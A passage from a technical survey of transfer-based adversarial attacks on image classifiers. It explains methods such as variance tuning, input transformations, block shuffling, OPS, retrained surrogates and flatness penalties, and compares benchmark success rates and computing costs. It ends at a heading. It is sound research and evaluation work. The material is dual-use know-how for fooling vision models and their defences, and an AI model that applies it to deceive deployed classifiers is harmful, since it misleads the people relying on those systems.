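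$$V(x_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(x_t + r_i,\, y) \;-\; \nabla_x L(x_t, y)$$

where rᵢ is the random change to copy i. They call V the gradient variance, although it is a difference and not a variance in the statistical sense. The resulting attack, VMI-FGSM, adds V from the previous step to the current gradient, then normalises and accumulates the sum as MI-FGSM does.

For example, suppose the gradient for one pixel is −0.3 at the current image but averages +0.2 over the copies, so V is +0.5. If the gradient at the next step is −0.2, the corrected value is +0.3, and the attack follows the general slope of the neighbourhood instead of the slope at that one image. Each step changes a pixel by at most 1.6 levels, which is small compared with the 24-level neighbourhood, so the corrected gradient stays close to the neighbourhood's average.

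With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception-v4, and from 13.1% to 32.8% on an adversarially trained version of Inception-v3. Even a neighbourhood of ε/5, about three brightness levels, improved transfer considerably. The published average in the standard test is 52.7%.

Theory partly explains why such averaging works. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves that averaging over Gaussian noise limits how fast the gradient can change from one point to the next. Abrupt changes over short distances are likely to be peculiarities of one surrogate, so a smoother gradient should transfer better to other models. The paper supports this last intuition with experiments but does not prove it. Attacks that extend the idea by also looking for flat maxima reach up to 77.5%.

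### Transformed inputs

Random noise is only one way to vary an image. An attacker can also resize it, shift it or cut it up. Gu and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\,L(T(x+\delta),\, y)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where T is a random transformation. At each step the attacker transforms the current image, computes the loss on the transformed version, and backpropagates through the transformation to find out how to change the original pixels. The victim eventually receives the untransformed image. The transformations serve only to make the perturbation work under many conditions instead of one.

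*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the approach with the diverse inputs method (DIM). With probability 0.5, DIM enlarges the image from 299 pixels a side to a random size below 330, then pads it with zeros to 330; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. Defenders had already used the same random resizing and padding to disrupt adversarial examples. A perturbation that still works after these changes depends less on exact pixel positions.

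DIM uses one version of the image per step, so it needs no more gradients than I-FGSM. When attacks built on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4, DIM raised the success rate from 14.8% to 35.5% on 5,000 images that all the tested networks classified correctly. Momentum alone gave 36.6%, and the two together gave 63.9%. In the standard test, DIM averages 49.6%. The benchmark includes momentum in DIM and most other attacks that transform inputs, so the fair comparison is with MI-FGSM, which uses momentum without transforming inputs and averages 38.3%.

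Other early methods used different transformations. The scale-invariant method averages the gradient over copies of the image with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and reaches 47.9%. The translation-invariant method is designed to produce a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow, so it blurs a single gradient instead, which has nearly the same effect. Its average of 38.8% is about the same as MI-FGSM's, but average success rises from 31.5% to 37.7% on the five defences and falls from 22.8% to 18.5% on the four vision transformers.

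#### Block shuffling

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) distort the image much more. Their attack, BSR, cuts the image into four blocks, shuffles them and rotates each by up to 24 degrees. It averages the gradient over 20 such versions at every step.

The argument for rearranging images is based on attention heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer. Different models produce different heatmaps for the same adversarial example, so a perturbation that targets only the regions important to the surrogate may miss those important to the victim. Rearranging an image changes the surrogate's heatmap, so one surrogate can stand in for several models that rely on different regions. The rearranged images are still recognisable enough to give useful gradients, since Inception-v3 classifies about 86.8%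 of them correctly.

BSR reaches 74.0% in the standard test. In its inventors' experiments, shuffling and rotation each improved transfer, and combining them worked best. Cutting the image into more than nine blocks reduced transfer, because the gradients then varied too much for 20 copies to average out. These experiments show that moderate disruption helps, but not that it does so by making heatmaps more consistent, since we would also expect an improvement from the smoothing argument.

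Attackers can also let an algorithm choose the transformations. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) describes L2T, an attack that gives each available operation a probability and updates these probabilities at every step so that it samples the more useful operations more often. Its average is 76.4%.

#### Perturbing both the transformation and the input

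The most successful attack in the benchmark makes no attempt to find the best transformation. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, combine random transformations with random noise in an attack called OPS. At each step, the default version

1. computes the gradient at the current adversarial image;
2. draws five random noise patterns of different strengths, the strongest changing pixels by up to 3ε;
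3. adds each pattern to the image and applies five random transformations to the result, each a chain of one to four simple operations such as scaling or resizing;
4. averages the 26 gradients and takes a momentum step.

OPS has an average success rate of 91.2% in the standard test. It fools the vision transformer ViT on 90.6% of images, compared with 14.5% for MI-FGSM and 54.3% for BSR. It fools the adversarially trained defence on 60.9% of images, while most gradient-based attacks fool it on close to 40%.

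The theory behind OPS is less convincing than its results. Guo, Liu and colleagues treat a transformation followed by the surrogate as a new model, and argue that a sample of such models resembles the unknown victims because all of them lie close to the surrogate. But they measure the distance between two models by the difference in their average loss on ordinary data, so two models that make entirely different mistakes are at distance zero if their average losses are equal. This matters because some of the toy networks in the superposition experiments were similarly accurate but shared few adversarial examples.

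*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that the resizing and padding used in DIM reduce transfer when the surrogate is a robust model, and that resizing causes most of the reduction. The usual test can't show this because its surrogate is an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Changes to backpropagation

The attacks described so far vary the image and leave the surrogate unchanged. An attacker who owns the surrogate can also change how it computes gradients. The forward pass stays the same, so the surrogate's outputs don't change, but the backward pass no longer returns the true gradient of the loss.

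The skip gradient method does this in residual networks such as ResNet-50. These networks consist of blocks that add something to their input instead of replacing it. A block computes z + f(z), where the branch f contains the learned layers and the plain z travels along a "skip connection". When a gradient passes backwards through the block, it is multiplied by

$$1 + f'(z) \quad \text{in ordinary backpropagation}, \qquad 1 + \gamma f'(z) \quad \text{in the skip gradient method}$$

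with γ between 0 and 1. The effect compounds over many blocks. If γ is 0.5, the part of the gradient that passes through four branches counts for only 0.5⁴, or one sixteenth, of its normal weight. The attack therefore relies more on the short routes through the network and less on the long chains of learned layers.

Linear backpropagation changes how the gradient passes through ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever ReLU outputs zero, because a small change to the input there doesn't change the output. Linear backpropagation lets the gradient through as if ReLU were not there. The later backward propagation attack refines this by replacing ReLU's on-off gradient with a smooth one. It does something similar for max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

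Wang and colleagues report average success rates of 46.5% for the skip gradient method, 46.6% for linear backpropagation and 66.5% for the backward propagation attack. Linear backpropagation helps mainly against networks built like the surrogate. Compared with MI-FGSM, it raises average success from 49.6% to 72.1% on the three other convolutional networks, but only from 22.8% to 30.7% on the four vision transformers.

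#### Token gradients in vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers alternate between attention, which passes information between tokens, and small networks that process each token separately. Token gradient regularisation scales down the gradient as it passes back through these layers and removes the entries for tokens with extreme values, so a few tokens can no longer dominate the perturbation. Another method, "Pay No Attention", does not pass the gradient back through the attention calculation and perturbs only a random selection of patches at a time.

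With ViT as the surrogate, token gradient regularisation averages 61.7%, and adaptive token tuning, which adjusts the scaling for each layer, averages 63.9%. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the altered gradients, because the benchmark has no result for plain MI-FGSM on the same surrogate. The ResNet-50 figures are not a suitable baseline, because changing the surrogate may itself improve or reduce transfer with any attack.

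### Retraining the surrogate

If a surrogate's gradient is too specific to that model, an attacker can train a surrogate whose gradient transfers better. The distribution relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes an existing classifier to keep labeling images correctly while matching its gradient to that of log p(x | y), where p(x | y) is the probability density of images x within class y. The gradient of log p(x | y) shows which changes would make an image more typical of its class. An attack on the fine-tuned surrogate changes the image in the opposite direction, making a picture of a dog less typical of dogs, which should make it harder to classify for any model trained on similar pictures.

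DRA averages 86.4% in the standard test, the highest of the methods that change the surrogate or its gradients. It is particularly strong against defences. It fools the adversarially trained model on 70.8% of images, compared with 60.9% for OPS, and a model protected by randomised smoothing on 85.7%, compared with 69.4% for OPS. Randomised smoothing averages predictions over noisy copies of the input.

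This success is some evidence that shared patterns in the data cause transfer, since DRA works by tying the surrogate's gradient to the data. It doesn't rule out other explanations, because fine-tuning also changes the network in other ways. Retraining alone isn't enough to match DRA. Other methods also train a surrogate specifically for transfer, but the meta-transfer attack averages only 47.0% and the dark surrogate model 58.3%.

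### Several surrogates

The counterpart of collecting more training data is attacking several surrogates at once. A perturbation that fools three models is less likely to depend on the details of any one of them. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* compares three ways to combine K models: averaging their losses, their predicted probabilities, or their logits, which are the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. Averaging the logits means attacking the single classifier

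$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where lₖ gives the logits of model k and wₖ is its weight. Each comparison used three networks as surrogates and kept a fourth as the victim. With Inception-v3 as the victim, MI-FGSM succeeded on 87.9% of images when it averaged logits, 83.3% when it averaged probabilities and 81.9% when it averaged losses. The best of the three surrogates on its own had managed 69.8%.

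The benchmark's ensemble figures need more correction than its others because the ensemble attacks use four surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), and the published average counts all four as victims. The basic ensemble, which weights the surrogates equally, has a published average of 66.8%, but it averages 52.2% on the nine models the attacker hadn't used. This is still a large gain over MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 alone, which averages about 28% on the same nine. However, BSR reaches 64.4% on them with a single surrogate.

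Wang and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that equal weights are suboptimal and that methods which adapt the weights or regularise the gradients do better. Of the four such methods they name, only AdaEA beats the basic ensemble, with a published average of 67.1%, and the other three fall below it. The More Bayesian Attack, which fine-tunes the surrogates and samples many slightly different versions of them, is the clear exception among the ensemble attacks. It averages 63.0% on the nine unused models. This suggests that the variety of models in an ensemble matters more than how the attacker weights them.

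Attackers can combine most of these methods, though the gains overlap. In Wang and He's tests against Inception-v4, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate by 28 points. It added only 3 points when MI-FGSM was already combined with resizing, translation and scaling, which had brought the success rate to 85.4%. That left less room for improvement, but the smaller gain also fits the idea that variance tuning and these transformations remove the same overfitting. Against adversarially trained Inception-v3, where the combination had reached only 64.1%, variance tuning still added 14 points.

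### Success and computing cost

The table gives the benchmark's published averages and the averages over models that the attacker did not use as surrogates.

| Attack | Published average (%) | Average without surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| VMI-FGSM (variance tuning) | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| DIM (resizing and padding) | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| BSR (block shuffling and rotation) | 74.0 | 71.9 |
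| OPS (random transformations and noise) | 91.2 | 90.4 |
| Skip gradient method | 46.5 | 42.1 |
| Linear backpropagation | 46.6 | 42.1 |
| Token gradient regularisation (ViT surrogate) | 61.7 | 58.6 |
| DRA (retrained surrogate) | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Basic ensemble (four surrogates) | 66.8 | 52.2 |

These attacks need very different amounts of computation, most of which goes into computing gradients. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate. Over ten steps, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and DIM each compute 10 gradients per image, BSR computes 200, and VMI-FGSM computes about 210. OPS computes T(NₚNₑ + 1), or 260 in the default version, where T is the number of steps, Nₑ is the number of noise patterns and Nₚ is the number of transformations applied to each. The skip gradient method and linear backpropagation still need only one gradient per step. Most of DRA's extra computation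 happens once, when the attacker retrains the surrogate.

Wang and colleagues urge researchers to report computing costs, but their own tables leave them out. Guo, Liu and colleagues provide a better comparison, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ViT as the victim:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Success on ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | about 210 | 28.3 |
| BSR | 200 | 41.1 |
| OPS, 5 noise patterns × 5 transformations | 260 | 58.7 |
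| OPS, 10 × 10 | 1,010 | 71.2 |
| OPS, 30 × 30 | 9,010 | 76.3 |

With a similar amount of computation, OPS succeeds about twice as often as VMI-FGSM. Extra computation then brings diminishing returns, since the last row uses almost nine times as many gradients as the one above it for a gain of 5 points. For short running times, DIM and a version of it that averages over several sizes do better than OPS. Guo, Liu and colleagues attribute this to chance, because resizing and padding is more effective than most of the operations OPS draws from, and a small sample often misses it.

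## How do penalty terms improve transfer?

Momentum, averaging and random transformations change how an attacker computes each step, but the aim is still to raise the surrogate's loss. An attacker can also change the aim, by adding a term that favours perturbations less tied to the surrogate:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) + \lambda\, R(x, \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

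R is the penalty term (or regularisation term) and λ is its weight. If R measures something undesirable, the attacker subtracts it instead of adding it. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary attack, and with a very large λ the resulting example may no longer fool even the surrogate. Penalty terms can also make a perturbation less visible or harder for software to detect, but those discussed here are meant to improve transfer.

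### Internal features

An ordinary attack targets only the surrogate's final output, which it may change by exploiting details of the last few layers. Feature terms reward disrupting the patterns that the surrogate detects in its intermediate layers, such as textures and shapes, because other models may rely on similar patterns.

One early method, transferable adversarial perturbations (TAP), adds two terms to the loss. In simplified form, it maximises

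$$L(x+\delta, y) + \lambda \sum_{l} \lVert \varphi_l(x+\delta) - \varphi_l(x) \rVert^2 + \eta \sum_i \big|(K * \delta)_i\big|$$

where φₗ(x) is the activity of layer l, and K∗δ replaces each entry of δ with a weighted average of its neighbours. The first extra term pushes the features in every layer away from those of the clean image. The second makes the perturbation smoother. If two neighbouring pixels change by +16 and −16 levels, their average change is zero and earns nothing, but if both change by +16, the average is 16.

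TAP rewards a change to any feature, including features that have no bearing on the label. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) gives each feature k in one intermediate layer a weight wₖ and minimises the weighted sum

$$\sum_k w_k\, \varphi_k(x+\delta), \qquad w_k = \text{average over masks } M \text{ of } \frac{\partial s_y(x \odot M)}{\partial \varphi_k}$$

Here s_y is the surrogate's score for the correct label, and x⊙M is the image with some pixels blanked out at random. The attack suppresses features with positive weights, which support the correct label, and strengthens those with negative weights. Averaging over many masked copies reduces the influence of features that matter only for one exact arrangement of pixels. FIA's weighted sum replaces the loss instead of being added to it, so FIA is not strictly a penalty method.

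Later methods mostly change the weights. The random patch attack (RPA) masks patches of several sizes instead of single pixels. The black-box feature-driven attack (BFA) recomputes the weights from the intermediate images that the attack produces, and treats supporting and opposing features differently. Across the 12 models other than the surrogate, the individual results that Wang and colleagues published average 33.1% success for MI-FGSM, 36.2% for FIA, 57.3% for RPA and 68.9% for BFA. FIA's original weights therefore improve only slightly on momentum alone, whereas those of RPA and BFA improve on it substantially.

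BFA also averages 73.5% on the four vision transformers, although it selects its features in a convolutional network. The attack changes only the pixels, so the victim model does not need to share that network's internal coordinates.

### Interactions between parts of a perturbation

Another penalty discourages perturbations whose parts work only jointly. Cut the perturbation into parts, such as patches, and let v(S) be the surrogate's loss when the attacker applies only the parts in a set S. The interaction between parts i and j is the average, over sets S of the other parts, of

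$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

If two parts of a perturbation each raise the loss by 1 alone and by 5 together, their interaction is +3, and the attack keeps only a fifth of its effect on a victim that is insensitive to one of them. If they instead raise the loss by 2 each and by 3 together, their interaction is −1, and the attack keeps two thirds of its effect on such a victim. The interaction-reduced attack (IR) therefore subtracts the average interaction from the loss.

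An image cut into 256 patches has 32,640 pairs, and each pair has an enormous number of possible sets S. With the averaging weights of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, nearly all the terms cancel. For n parts, the average interaction over all pairs is

$$\frac{1}{n-1} \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \big[\, v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all except } i) - v(\{i\}) + v(\varnothing) \,\big]$$

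The attacker only has to compare what each part adds after all the others with what it adds before any of them, and can estimate the sum from a random sample of parts.

IR averages 33.3% on the 12 models other than the surrogate, practically the same as MI-FGSM. Penalising interactions did not make perturbations more transferable in this test, although transferable perturbations may well have weaker interactions.

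### Flat maxima

The most successful penalties concern the shape of the loss around the adversarial example. The idea comes from training, where networks whose loss stays low when their parameters change slightly often do better on new data. By analogy, an adversarial example should transfer better if it lies at a flat maximum, where the surrogate's loss stays high nearby, than if it lies at a narrow peak.

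A simple case shows why this might work. Suppose the victim's loss has the same shape as the surrogate's but is shifted by a small amount s, so that L_victim(x) = L_surrogate(x + s). An example on a peak narrower than the shift may then have a low loss on the victim. If the surrogate's loss is high at every point within ξ of the example, and no entry of s exceeds ξ, the example must also have a high loss on the victim. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises exactly this guaranteed value:

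$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \min_{|n_i| \le \xi} \; L(x+\delta+n,\, y)$$

At each step, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) runs an inner attack that searches for the small change to the adversarial example that lowers the loss most. The outer attack then raises the loss at that changed point. The inner search makes RAP slow.

#### A gradient penalty without second derivatives

It is cheaper to penalise the slope. At a smooth maximum the gradient is zero, and on a plateau it stays small nearby. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *GNP Attack*, therefore subtract the gradient's length from the loss. Writing g for the gradient of L with respect to the input, the new objective and its gradient are

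$$L(x) - \lambda \lVert g \rVert, \qquad g - \lambda H u, \quad \text{where } u = \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each coordinate of the image changes. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it has over 22 billion entries. But the formula needs only the product Hu, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves in the direction u. Two gradients are enough to estimate this, a technique called finite differences:

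$$H u \approx \frac{\nabla L(x + r u) - \nabla L(x)}{r}$$

Each step of the gradient norm penalty attack (GNP) then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ at the current image.
2. Move a temporary copy of the image a short distance r in the direction of g₁.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ at the copy.
4. Combine them into (1 + β)g₁ − βg₂, where β = λ/r, and use the sign of the result to change the original image.

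Wu and colleagues set β to 0.8. If one pixel's entry is 0.3 in g₁ and 0.75 in g₂, the combined value is 1.8 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.75 = −0.06. I-FGSM would raise this pixel, but GNP lowers it, because raising it would take the image to a steeper part of the loss. If another pixel's entries are 0.2 and 0.1, the combined value is 0.28, and GNP raises the pixel, as I-FGSM would.

A longer step r tests a larger region but makes the straight-line estimate of Hu less accurate. Success changed little over a wide range of r and β.

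Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, tested how much the approximation loses. They attacked Inception-v3 with I-FGSM and measured transfer to four other networks:

| Version of I-FGSM | Average success on four victims (%) | Time for 1,000 images (seconds) | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30.1 | 52 | 1,631 |
| Penalty with second derivatives | 40.5 | 470 | 7,887 |
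| Penalty with finite differences | 39.2 | 96 | 1,631 |

The approximation kept about nine tenths of the gain and took a fifth of the running time. The slower version must have computed the product Hu by differentiating through the gradient calculation rather than storing the whole Hessian, which would take up about 288 gigabytes for images of 299 × 299 pixels.

#### From one point to a neighbourhood

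In Wu and colleagues' own tests on ten convolutional victims, GNP raised MI-FGSM's average success rate from 62.8% to 79.0%. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, GNP averages 43.6%, only 5 points above MI-FGSM. The gain is smaller partly because the benchmark also includes vision transformers and defences. GNP leads by about 10 points on the three other convolutional networks, 7 on the vision transformers and 2 on the defences. Wu and colleagues also took 100 steps instead of 10.

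GNP measures the slope very close to the current image, after a temporary step of length 0.01 on pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, this step changes each value by less than a hundredth of a brightness level.

The penalising gradient norm attack (PGN), which Ge and colleagues introduced, samples gradients much further from the image. At each step it picks 20 random points around the image, changing each pixel value by up to 3ε, or 48 brightness levels. It averages the gradient at each point with one taken slightly downhill from that point. For small steps this is the same correction as GNP's, since adding a gradient from downhill has the same effect as subtracting one from uphill. PGN then averages over all 20 points and adds momentum.

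PGN computes about 400 gradients per image. RAP computed about 3,400 with the settings that Ge and colleagues used, yet PGN transferred better. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, RAP fooled Inception-v4 on 84.5% of images and an adversarially trained network on 31.9%, while PGN fooled them on 90.6% and 45.3%.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches in an attack now known as maximin expected flatness (MEF). MEF maximises the average loss over 20 nearby points minus λ times the standard deviation σ of those losses. Random points tend to have similar losses as the attack proceeds, so σ soon stops being informative. MEF therefore first moves each point slightly in a direction that should make the objective worse. It estimates this direction from gradients computed in earlier steps, so it needs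 about 200 gradients per image, half as many as PGN.

Qiu and colleagues show that their objective becomes RAP's when it uses only one point and the attack searches the whole neighbourhood for the worst case. They also derive PGN as a special case, because σ is roughly proportional to the gradient's length over a small region. But PGN samples points up to 48 brightness levels away, where the linear approximation behind this result is doubtful.

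The next table compares these attacks in the benchmark. It also includes the gradient relevance attack (GRA), which averages gradients over nearby points and damps pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign, but has no term for flatness.

| Attack | Published average (%) | Average without the surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| GNP | 43.6 | 38.9 |
| RAP | 53.6 | 49.8 |
| GRA | 67.9 | 65.4 |
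| PGN | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| MEF | 77.5 | 75.7 |

GRA comes within 3 points of PGN, which suggests that most of PGN's success comes from averaging over a wide neighbourhood and not from the penalty. Ge and colleagues' own experiments support this. A gradient penalty measured at a single random point added an average of 5.3 points to I-FGSM and 7.2 to MI-FGSM, far less than PGN's 35-point lead over MI-FGSM in the benchmark.

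The penalty in MEF probably matters even less. Qiu and colleagues set λ to the step size divided by the number of steps, which is about 0.0006, so σ has almost no influence on the direction of a step. The attack therefore mostly maximises the average loss over nearby points that it has moved towards lower loss. This still favours broad plateaus over narrow peaks, so these results count against the penalty terms more than against flatness itself.

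### Does flatness cause transfer?

Qiu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that flatness correlates with transfer. They made adversarial examples from 100 images with nine attacks, measured how steeply the surrogate's loss changed around each example, and compared this slope with the success rate on other networks. The rank correlation was −0.90 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and −0.87 with Inception-v3, so attacks that reached flatter regions usually transferred better.

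The exceptions are large, however. EMI-FGSM, a variant of MI-FGSM that averages gradients along the previous direction, has no flatness term.

| Attack (ResNet-50 surrogate) | Slope of the loss around the example | Success on other networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EMI-FGSM | 0.369 | 79.1 |
| RAP | 0.065 | 79.6 |
| PGN | 0.100 | 89.4 |
| MEF (first version) | 0.063 | 94.0 |

RAP's examples were almost six times flatter than EMI-FGSM's but transferred no better. PGN's were less flat than RAP's but transferred about 10 percentage points more often. Qiu and colleagues consider the standard deviation of the loss a better guide to transfer than the slope. With ResNet-50, however, the standard deviation ranged only from 0.394 to 0.408, while success rates ranged from 58% to 94%.

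One response is that the usual measures capture the wrong kind of flatness. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) distinguishes similar loss values from small gradients, since the loss can be nearly equal at several sampled points and still rise and fall sharply between them. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) argues that existing methods rely too heavily on flatness at a single, locally sharpest point and neglect points the attack reaches later. These refinements may well produce better attacks, but they also make the hypothesis harder to refute, because any failure of a flat example to transfer can be explained by saying it was flat in the wrong sense.

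*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that flatness also has to come with a high loss. A clean image that the surrogate classifies very confidently often lies in a very flat region where the loss is close to zero.

The link between flatness and transfer has weaker support from theory than from experiments. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, derived a bound on transferability and concluded that greater flatness does not guarantee better transfer. RAP's guarantee holds if the victim's loss is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, but a victim with a differently shaped loss may classify the image correctly however flat the surrogate's maximum is. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based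 Adversarial Attacks* accordingly adds a second condition, that the adversarial example should also lie close to a local optimum of each model.

#### Smooth surrogates and similar gradients

A rival explanation concerns the models rather than the individual example. A surrogate is smooth if its gradient changes slowly from one input to the next. Even if the surrogate and the victim have similar gradients at the clean image, those gradients may differ by the end of a long attack. They are more likely to stay similar if they change slowly. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (2024) gives a lower bound on transferability that rises as the surrogate becomes smoother. The explanation also fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that simple, strongly regularised surrogates transfer better on average.

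Making a surrogate smoother can also make it less similar to the victim. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses this trade-off to explain why adversarial training with small perturbations makes a better surrogate, while training with large ones makes a worse one. Both make the surrogate smoother, but training with large perturbations also makes its gradients less like those of ordinary victims. The flatness hypothesis alone doesn't predict the worse result with large perturbations, since a smoother surrogate should have flatter maxima.

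Gradient similarity doesn't fully explain transfer either. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) tracked it while surrogates were training and found that greater similarity was associated with more successful attacks for every pair of models. Similarity and transfer rose sharply at the same point in training, but in many cases similarity stayed high after transfer had passed its peak.

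Smoothness and similarity are therefore better guides to choosing a surrogate, but the surrogate's smoothness can't explain why a penalty helps when the surrogate stays the same. In Ge and colleagues' test with finite differences, the penalty raised success by 9 points with the network, the images and the number of steps all fixed. This is good evidence that seeking flatter regions helps somewhat, but it doesn't show that flatness is the direct cause. The penalty may also have moved the examples to places where the surrogate's gradient is more similar to the victim's.

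## How often does transfer succeed, and can the published numbers be trusted?

Most of the success rates in the last two sections come from one benchmark. Other teams that ran some of the same tests got very different numbers. In one test, the attacker computes examples on ResNet-50 with plain I-FGSM or PGD and a budget of 16/255, then tries them on Inception-v3. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports a success rate of 12.2%, Wang and colleagues report 17.7%, and *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2026) reports 43.6%.

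The number of steps can't explain the gap, since the lowest figure comes from 40 steps and the highest from 50. The choice of images is also an unlikely cause, because both teams used 5,000 ImageNet validation images that their networks classified correctly. The networks may differ, though, because "ResNet-50" names an architecture, and several trained versions are in circulation. Wang and colleagues warn that newer versions in a popular software library are more robust, and recommend that everyone use them. Inception-v3 also takes larger images than ResNet-50, so how each team resized the adversarial images could matter.

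Rankings of attacks within a single test are more informative than the raw percentages, but they also depend on which networks are attacked. Yu and colleagues tried 12 attacks on 18 networks of four types. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the translation-invariant method did worse than PGD on the convolutional network VGG-16, succeeding on 31% of images compared with 41%. The same method was the best of nine attacks on a "dynamic" network, which first processes a shrunken image and then zooms in if its confidence is low. It succeeded on 24% of images there, compared with 8% for PGD.

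Even the same comparison can give different results in different studies. Variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate by about 15 points in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but Yu and colleagues found that it lowered success on 16 of 17 victims. The attack is nominally the same, so the difference probably comes from a setting, such as the number of steps or random copies.

### Weak baselines

Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that Wang and colleagues list after VMI-FGSM, ten have a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM. Among attacks that transform the input, the diversity ensemble method (DEM), a 2020 version of DIM that averages gradients over several resized copies, has an average success rate of 68.1%, and seven of the 15 listed after it do worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons. Some researchers left out the strongest earlier attack of the same kind, and several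 compared a new transformation with gradient-based attacks, which tend to be weaker.

An attack that scores below VMI-FGSM isn't necessarily worse. GNP averages 43.6%, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM, but it needs only 20 gradients per image instead of about 210. The benchmark tables don't account for this difference in computation.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 164 black-box attacks and found another kind of unfair comparison, in which researchers give their own attack more information than they give the baseline. In one such case, Suya and Suri's team let the baseline use surrogate models too, and the claimed improvement disappeared. They also recommend comparing transfer attacks by running time instead of the usual fixed number of steps, because an attack with faster steps can take many more of them in the same time.

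Extra steps do not help every attack. Zhao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM and its close relatives reach their best transfer within ten steps and may then get worse, while most other types of attack are still improving. Comparing attacks at any fixed number of steps therefore favours some over others, so Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps.

Rounding is a more mundane problem. Several studies test adversarial examples with unrounded pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels per colour channel. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each example as an image before testing it.

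### Does DIM beat its successors?

Zhao and colleagues concluded that DIM, the early attack that randomly resizes and pads the image, outperforms all the similar attacks that followed it, but Wang and colleagues rank several of these above DIM. The table compares their results for ordinary victims, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate in both. Admix mixes a faint image of another class into the input.

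| Attack | Wang and colleagues, average of seven victims (%) | Zhao and colleagues, average of four victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | 50.9 | 76.2 |
| Translation-invariant method | 31.1 | 72.6 |
| Scale-invariant method | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| Variance tuning | 54.6 | 72.7 |
| Admix | 61.1 | 62.5 |

Admix goes from first place to last. Most of the conflict seems to come from the number of altered copies each attack averages over at every step. In their usual forms, DIM uses one copy and variance tuning uses 20. Zhao and colleagues gave every attack five copies. They also varied the number, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim. Variance tuning with 20 copies succeeded on 68.6% of images and DIM with one copy on 65.4%, but DIM with 20 copies reached 76.5%.

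Wang and colleagues' own results support this explanation. DEM, which is roughly DIM with several copies, averages 76.4% on the seven victims in the table, far above Admix's average.

Other differences between the studies probably matter less. Zhao and colleagues used 50 steps instead of 10, but DIM and the translation-invariant method stayed ahead at every number of steps they tried. They also tested each attack without momentum or any other borrowed technique, but the order within each category stayed much the same when they added a technique from another. The translation-invariant method is an exception, and its scores may differ so much because Wang and colleagues' version uses a single blurred gradient, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged over several copies.

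Zhao and colleagues attribute DIM's success to its more varied inputs. They measured how much each transformation changed the surrogate's score for its top answer, and DIM's average change was over 100 times larger than that of the translation-invariant method. But the measure poorly predicts how the other methods rank on transfer. Variance tuning changed the score less than the scale-invariant method did, yet transferred better.

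Zhao and colleagues found that DIM beats its successors, but they tested only four, the latest from 2021. On the seven victims in the table, BSR averages 84.5% and OPS 96.5%, so both beat even DEM. Extra computation may explain part of their lead but not all of it, since Guo, Liu and colleagues found DIM ahead of OPS only for short running times. DIM is therefore a much stronger baseline than it appears in its usual one-copy version, but the best recent attacks beat it.

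### The budget and the surrogate

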